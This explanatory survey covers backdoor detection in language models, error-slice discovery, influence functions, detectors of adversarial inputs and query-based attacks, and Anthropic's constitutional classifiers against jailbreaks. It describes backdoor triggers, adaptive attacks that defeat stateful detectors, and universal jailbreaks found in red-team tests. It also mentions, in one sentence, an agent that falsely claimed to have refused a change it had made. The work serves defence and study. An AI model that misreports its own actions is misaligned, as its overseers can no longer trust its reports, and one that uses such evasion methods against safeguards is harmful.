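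1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied output.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the output and splits them into candidate triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model pay less attention to the question, become more certain of its next words, and give an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give.
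4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

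Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT, from Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
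| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. ICLScan had an advantage because the researchers supplied the exact behavior that the backdoor caused. It detected nothing without that information.

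Microsoft's scanner finds candidates without such a hint, but its last step depends on the type of backdoor. It used one measure for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and another for those that produce insecure code, so a backdoor with a different effect might need a new measure. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The researchers didn't run the rest of the scanner, but its later steps would have had little relevant output to analyze.

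In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on about 800 backdoored language models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and kept finding general jailbreaks that didn't use the backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by attack success rate. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the list, and a real tester wouldn't know to include it. Recognising a trigger therefore seems much easier than finding candidates, which Microsoft's scanner tries to do using memorised text.

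Detection rates also depend on how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data, and found that this strongly affected whether existing detectors caught them. Harmless differences in training can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how further training has changed a model's weights. Its developers set the alarm threshold using clean models that were all trained in one way. They then tested six clean models, including some trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each weight update), and the detector wrongly flagged two. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all the backdoored models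 in that test.

A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. TrojAI's teams could weaken backdoors but couldn't be sure that a repaired model was free of them. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a language model's backdoor. Replacing the model is safer if a suitable alternative exists.

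## What can analysing a model's errors tell its developers?

A model makes mistakes even when it has no backdoor and nobody is attacking it. Unlike a crash report, a wrong label contains no clue to its cause. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked for tools to analyse classification errors and automatically suggest repairs. Researchers have since built tools to find what a model's mistakes have in common, and others to trace a mistake to the training examples that led to it.

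### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs, 500 of them taken at night.

| Photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 9,200 | 96.8% |
| Night | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Night photographs make up 5% of the test set and account for 40% of the errors. If accuracy on them dropped from 60% to 40%, average accuracy across the whole set would fall by only one point, to 94%. The night photographs are an error slice, a describable group of inputs on which a model does worse than its average.

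In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They scored it by log loss, which is 0 for a perfect model and about 0.69 for one that guesses at random. The overall loss was 0.35, but it was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates, who numbered about 400 out of 30,000.

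### Searching recorded attributes

Slice Finder, a tool built by Chung and colleagues, automatically searches data with recorded attributes for groups on which a model performs poorly. These groups, called slices, are defined by one or more attribute values, such as "education = doctorate" or "country = Germany and sex = male". The search starts with single attributes and adds another only to slices it hasn't already flagged as problems, so the developer gets the simplest description that fits.

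For each slice S, the tool compares the model's losses with those on all the remaining data, S′. It uses Welch's t-test to check whether the difference could be chance:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|),

where μ is the average loss, σ² is the variance of the losses and |S| is the number of examples. In a large dataset, though, even a trivial difference produces a large t. The tool therefore also requires a minimum effect size,

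φ = √2 · (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′),

which doesn't grow with the amount of data. If S and S′ each contain 100,000 examples with a variance of 1, and their average losses differ by 0.02, t is about 4.5 and looks conclusive. The effect size is only 0.02, and by the usual rule of thumb even 0.2 is small. The doctorate slice has an effect size of 0.33.

Testing many slices also raises the risk of false alarms. Twenty attributes with ten values each give 200 single-attribute slices and 19,000 pairs. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless slice, eight tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Slice Finder starts with a limited allowance for false discoveries, which shrinks as it runs tests and partly recovers each time it confirms a slice. It tests the simplest and largest slices first, because they are the most likely to be real and matter most to overall accuracy.

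Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder by flipping labels at random in chosen slices of the data. It identified those slices much more accurately than a method that grouped similar examples. But Slice Finder can search only recorded attributes. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and they often miss patients who haven't yet been treated. Hospital records may not include whether a drain is visible in the X-ray, in which case Slice Finder can't use that attribute to find the error.

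### Searching for slices without labels

When nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, a tool can look for slices in a network's internal activations. The last layer before the output turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search this space for a region where the model does badly. Their tool gives each input i, with activations xᵢ, a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

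kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

It then adjusts the centre and the width, which τ controls, to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. Without that minimum, the search would narrow to the single example with the highest loss.

On a popular model that labels product reviews as positive or negative, the first region the tool found contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labelled negative because it was trained only on English. A developer who sorted the reviews by loss would have missed this, because the reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a CD that carried a four-star rating. On a face dataset, the tool found groups of side views, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light and Asian faces, without using any labels for age or race.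 Results on chest X-rays and question answering were more ambiguous.

Spotlight returns examples, and a person has to work out what they share. Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, also suggests a description. It works in three steps:

1. A separate network, trained on pictures and their captions, converts each input into a list of numbers. It places pictures and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog".
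2. The tool groups inputs that are close together and on which the model makes similar errors.
3. It looks for the phrase that lies nearest to each group.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice the model was bad at. In some cases the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. In others, the model had learned to rely on something that merely tended to accompany the right answer, like the chest drain. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. Because it missed nearly two-thirds of the known slices, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no weak spots.

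### Do people draw the right conclusion?

A developer who reads "fails on stop signs in snow" may pay for new photographs of snowy stop signs, so it matters whether the description is true. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer-science students. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images on which an object detector had performed poorly, and wrote down what kind of image caused the errors. The groups came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the detector's errors.

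The researchers then looked for new images that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They measured the detector's accuracy on these images and counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
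| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study had few participants and only five types of object, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more reliable than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the tools work. For example, a detector might find the broccoli in 80 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza, which is about its usual rate for broccoli. A tool that looks for errors may show the developer only the 20 failures. Because all of them contain pizza, the developer wrongly concludes that pizza is causing the errors.

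The students also disagreed with one another. Only 25% of the groups got the same description from all three students who saw them. Developers therefore need to check a description on fresh data, which most slice-discovery tools leave to the user.

### Starting from a list of skills

Developers can also begin with a guess about what a model might get wrong and write tests for it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a tool called CheckList for doing this with language models. It offers a list of skills, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events, and three types of test for each:

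- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make it more positive.

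The last two need no labels because they compare two outputs, as DeepTest does with steering angles. A tester can write a template such as "I didn't [verb] the [thing]" and have the tool fill it in hundreds of ways.

The researchers ran CheckList on the sentiment-analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The table shows how often each service failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
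|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Negate a negative ("not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Put the negation last ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although both had scored above 91% on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. Those sentences evidently contained other clues to the right answer. Current language models would very likely pass most of these tests, but a developer can use the same method with harder tests.

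A Microsoft team spent about five hours using CheckList on a product that the team and its customers had tested for years, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. People with the list of skills found 5.5, and people who also had the templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, which suggests that testers mainly lacked ideas about what to try.

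### Tracing an error to the training data

A developer may know that a classifier fails at night without knowing why. The 2018 appendix pointed to influence functions as a way to fix such errors. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its output would change if one training example were given more or less weight.

The derivation starts from a trained model whose weights θ make the average training loss as small as possible. At such a minimum the slope of the average loss is zero. Now give one training example z a little extra weight, ε. Its own loss has a slope at θ, ∇L(z), so the total slope is no longer zero and the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights change. A table of second derivatives, the Hessian H, records this. The weights settle where the two slopes cancel:

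H · Δθ + ε · ∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

To find the effect on a test input, multiply this shift by the slope of the loss on that input. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of z on the test loss is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing an example from a set of n is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the test loss changes by about −I/n.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how good the approximation is. The model predicts θ for every example, its loss is half the squared error, and its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best θ is their average, 3, and H is 1. The slope for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −3/4, to 2.25. Retraining without it gives 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. On a test value of 0, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 2.25, and it actually falls by 2.5. The gap shrinks as the training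 set grows, because each example is then a smaller share of the data.

For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing only its product with one vector at a time. They tried the method on several tasks a developer might face.

In one experiment, researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset with 4,147 training examples, then simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting the wrong labels. Checking the emails with the most influence on the model first repaired the dataset faster than starting with those with the highest loss or checking emails at random.

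In another experiment, the researchers predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children. The cause was hard to identify from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated how much each training patient had influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children scored 30 to 40 times higher than any other patient. This comes close to suggesting a repair automatically, because the obvious remedy is to collect records from more children.

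An attacker can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang calculated how to alter a training image to most damage the prediction on one test image. Their classifier, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of those 591 (57%), they could flip the answer by changing one training image, too slightly for a person to see. With two altered images they could flip 77%, and with ten they could flip all but one. They attacked each test image separately, and they retrained only the network's last layer, which made it an easier target than a network trained from scratch.

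### When the estimates fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Deep networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the measured effects of removing examples and retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means that the estimates put the examples in exactly the right order. In each case, the test image was the one with the highest loss.

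| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The method of comparison may be partly responsible. When they continued training the original model without removing any photographs, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change large enough to hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

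In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts, and found that three caused most of it. Retraining usually starts from fresh random weights, while the formula describes small changes to the model's existing weights. The calculation also includes a damping term, which keeps it stable but penalises large changes. And if the original training stopped early, retraining changes the model simply by training it for longer. The formula does give a good estimate of what would happen if a developer took the existing model and removed one example's effect while keeping the model's other predictions much the same. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that the estimates hold for a short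 period of further training on the changed data, and become less accurate after that.

Developers can therefore reasonably use influence scores to choose which examples to inspect, including for wrong labels, but the scores predict poorly how a retrained model will behave.

### Attribution in large models

Later methods try to make the calculation practical for bigger networks. The method in *TRAK* (2023) treats the network as if it were linear near its final weights, compresses each example's gradient by random projection and averages the results over several trained models. Using more models improves the estimates but takes more computation. According to the mathematical analysis in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest, though compressing the gradients too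 far can destroy even that separation.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models using EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian. They found that the top-ranked training texts often shared surface features with the model's output, such as wording. Later studies of facts were also discouraging. In one by Ruis and colleagues, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

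None of these studies could show for certain which texts had taught the model a given thing. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which they would know. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular feature, such as a word like "himself" that refers back to the subject, and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set.

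For sentences such as "There are few cars", the share reached 86%. It was at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for "himself" and similar pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. A plain keyword search got a perfect score on "himself", beating every influence method. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were loosely relevant. For a fact about Paris and France, for example, a typical result mentioned only Paris or only France. The models were small and used designs from 2019. Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence scores may pick up more abstract similarities in larger models.

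Their experiment also has implications for repairing models. Retraining without the sentences that supported a set of Wikipedia facts reduced accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 percentage points. The retrained model also got some facts right that the original had got wrong. For example, removing Warsaw from the texts stopped the model from confusing it with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Deleting the data that seem responsible for a behaviour may therefore leave that behaviour in place and change something else.

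Developers can now use open-source libraries for these methods, including Bergson, which Sindlinger and colleagues used, and the one that *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes for language models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such methods by how much they help with decisions about training data. That seems a fairer test for a development tool than agreement with a formula.

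### Grouping failures in transcripts

An agent's failure may be spread over hundreds of steps, and thousands of transcripts are too many for developers to read themselves, so some newer tools use language models to read them. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and names each group. It is mainly meant to show how people use a model, including how they misuse it. Docent, released in 2025 by the research lab Transluce, is meant for debugging agents. A developer describes a behaviour, such as giving up early, in plain language, and a language model finds and groups the transcripts where it occurs.

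Johnson and colleagues warn that a convincing group name is still a guess about the cause. This probably applies to both Domino and Clio, because their steps are similar. A developer can test the guess by running the agent on new tasks that fit the group's description and on similar tasks that don't. Transcripts can also mislead a tool that reads only the agent's account. Such a tool would misclassify runs like those in Khurdi's study, where the agent claimed it had refused to make a change that it had made.

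### From diagnosis to a tested repair

CodeMender tests its own patches for memory faults, but no tool covered here both repairs a model's errors and tests the repair. Slice discovery produces a group of inputs, CheckList a failure rate, and influence functions a ranked list of training examples. A person still has to decide whether to correct labels, collect more data or change the training method. The spam experiment came closest, because once the checker found a wrong label, the repair was to correct it.

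Developers can also rewrite influential examples instead of deleting them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, rewriting and giving extra weight to the same examples during the later training of language models. It cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes, so developers have to retrain the model to find out whether any of these repairs worked. Retraining can take a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), checking attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single chip.

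Testing the repair also requires enough data. Suppose new training photographs raise the road-sign classifier's accuracy at night from 60% to 70%. With 500 fresh night photographs for each measurement, the margin of error on the improvement is about 6 percentage points, so the gain is clear, but with only 40 it is about 21 points, and the gain could be luck. The developer also needs to know whether anything else got worse. Slice Finder can help by looking for groups on which the new model is worse, if the developer supplies the new model's loss minus the old model's.

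Even a successful repair of this kind may do little against an attacker. These tools mostly rank errors by how many ordinary inputs they affect, which is sensible when the inputs come from drivers or customers, but an attacker chooses the input. If a classifier misclassifies one photograph in 10,000, its accuracy is 99.99%, and no slice tool will find a pattern in so few errors. Somebody who finds one of those photographs can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. The stop sign with stickers wouldn't have appeared in a normal test set, and a backdoored model has no weak slice until somebody adds the trigger. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems.

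A weak slice can still help an attacker, who could wait until dark, when the model would misread 40% of signs without any tampering. Fixing the model's errors on that slice removes this option, but it doesn't prepare the model for inputs an attacker has deliberately searched for, which is the purpose of adversarial training.

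## Can a deployed system recognise hostile inputs and probing?

Even the best adversarially trained classifiers fail on some altered inputs, so the operator of a released model may want to detect hostile inputs as they arrive. A detector only has to flag an input as suspicious, not find the correct answer, so that the system can refuse to answer or fall back on a safe action. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the example of a drone that returns to its base. They add that an operator who notices failed attempts may be able to stop the attacker before an attack succeeds.

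### Judging one input at a time

Some detectors measure how far an input is from normal data. The developer records measurements for normal images, such as the network's internal activations, and sets a limit that 99% of those images stay within. The detector rejects any input outside that limit. This works only if adversarial examples differ from normal images in a way that a program can measure, even though people can't see it.

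Feature squeezing instead checks whether a prediction survives a small transformation. The tool simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of shades each pixel can have or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then runs the model on both versions and compares the results:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁,

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0 to 2.

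Suppose a road-sign classifier gives an ordinary stop sign probabilities of 0.95 for "stop", 0.03 for "speed limit" and 0.02 for "give way". After squeezing, the probabilities are 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, and the absolute differences add up to a score of 0.08. An adversarial version of the sign gets 0.04, 0.94 and 0.02 before squeezing. Squeezing removes most of the attacker's change, so the probabilities become 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the score is 1.68. For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, Xu and colleagues set the limit at about 1.14.

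Reducing the number of shades works best against small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing works best against large changes to a few. The tool therefore tries several transformations and uses the highest score. With limits set to give a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These averages depend on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the tool caught every example from one of the strongest attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it would stop one that was.

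Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to recognise adversarial images, others looked for statistical differences, and two blurred or randomised the input. Six of the ten did much worse than expected even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Two of the trained networks caught about 98% of adversarial digits, but on CIFAR-10 they could catch 70% only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

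Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, and all ten failed against attacks tailored to them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors had relied on side effects of particular attacks, which other adversarial examples need not have.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Anyone could then build a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered image x̂, it works in two steps:

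1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original x is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right.

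Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The theorem lets a reader compare claims about detectors with better-established results for classifiers. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

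The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to make a classifier more robust by giving it more time to run, and that the limit seemed to be data. The theorem also assumes that the detector sees one input at a time, but an operator can often see earlier queries too.

### Watching for a search

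A black-box attacker usually needs thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, most of them slight variations on one image. Ordinary customers rarely send such a series. Stateful detection looks for this pattern across a sequence of queries. It is the closest counterpart to the alarm for remote vulnerability scanning that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2018.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a separate query history for each account. A small network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers and is trained to give similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a limit, the provider closes the account.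 The researchers set the limit so that only 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

Two attacks run without any attempt to hide succeeded every time. One took an average of 14,720 queries and raised 288 alarms, while the other took 325,200 queries and raised 6,377. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce a single adversarial example. Both attacks averaged one alarm for every 51 queries, which is about as fast as this detector can respond, since it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each alarm.

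Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own detector, and these weakened it but didn't defeat it. A detector of this kind can't recognise an attack prepared entirely on another model, as Wang and colleagues' road-sign stickers were. It would also be a poor monitor for model extraction, because the queries can be quite different from one another.

If accounts are cheap, closing them one by one won't stop a determined attacker. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore keep a single record of queries from all accounts and reject suspicious queries without closing anything. Comparing one photograph directly with a million earlier ones took them 23 minutes, so their tool, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints:

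1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 neighbouring values and puts each run through a hash function, together with a secret random value. A CIFAR-10 photograph produces 3,053 hashes.
3. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. It flags the query if more than 25 of the 50 match any one stored fingerprint.

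Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so near-copies have nearly identical fingerprints. Unrelated photographs share very few hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which hashes the tool will keep.

Blacklight detected all five kinds of attack on all four image tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It usually detected an attack within 2 to 7 queries, or 19 to 48 for one slower attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is stronger evidence on CIFAR-10, where the typical attack needed between 760 and 6,447 queries without the detector, than on handwritten digits, where most attacks didn't finish within 100,000 queries even without it. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, because it resets after each alarm. Attackers who kept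 going after each alarm succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight withstood several adaptive attacks that Li and colleagues designed to test it. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then tested a stronger adaptive attack on four stateful detectors, including Blacklight and the one from 2019. Earlier attacks had a success rate close to 0% against the best of these detectors. The new attack reached almost 100% against all four on several datasets, using a practical number of queries. Its success rate stayed high even when the researchers modified the detectors.

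A newer detector may be harder to beat. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues' attack still succeeds against it, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper also argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same, though this is harder to establish than the result for one attack.

An operator can also catch more attacks by making a detector more sensitive. Lowering Blacklight's limit from 25 matching hashes to 15 helped it catch attacks that made larger changes, but raised its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how often such detectors can catch attacks and analyse how the trade-off with false positives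 affects an attacker's progress.

### Why most alarms can be false

When hostile inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if a detector makes few mistakes. If one input in 10,000 is hostile, a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% classifies 99% of all inputs correctly, but only about 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are hostile, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate, then

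share of alarms that are real = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

The table keeps the true positive rate at 99% and one input in 10,000 hostile.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would add only one real alarm per million inputs, so an operator who wants more trustworthy alarms has to reduce the false ones. Xu and colleagues warn that a detector with many false positives is useless for many security tasks when most inputs are harmless. Their 5% false positive rate would be too high for a busy service unless an alarm triggered only a minor response, such as a second check.

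Stateful detectors have an advantage here because they can wait for several alarms before acting. If each harmless query has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, a customer who sends 100 queries has about a 10% chance of raising at least one, but only about a 0.015% chance of raising three or more. The attacks on Chen and colleagues' detector raised hundreds of alarms. These figures hold only if false alarms are independent, and a customer who uploads successive frames of a video could easily raise many.

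A second check can also reduce false alarms. If two detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and make unrelated mistakes, only 0.01% of harmless inputs will fail both. Real detectors tend to share some mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

### Classifiers around a language model

Jailbreaks can get past a language model's safety training, so some companies also run separate classifiers on users' inputs and the model's outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which mainly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

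The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of harmless and harmful requests and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and versions written as jailbreaks, then train two classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate gets too high. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

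Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month test of a prototype classifier system, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The developers then built a less restrictive version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

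Anthropic also ran a public test in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the test. Researchers also used adaptive attacks to defeat many other published defences in 2025.

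Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the input classifier with one that reads each answer together with the request that led to it, which was more accurate but needed more computation. To save computation, they then put a lighter classifier in front of it. An exchange flagged by the first classifier goes to the second instead of being refused, so false alarms at the first stage use some computation but don't bother the user.

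In the final version, the first check is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already calculates while generating text. Such a probe for a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier. The combined score works better than either score alone, partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

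The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
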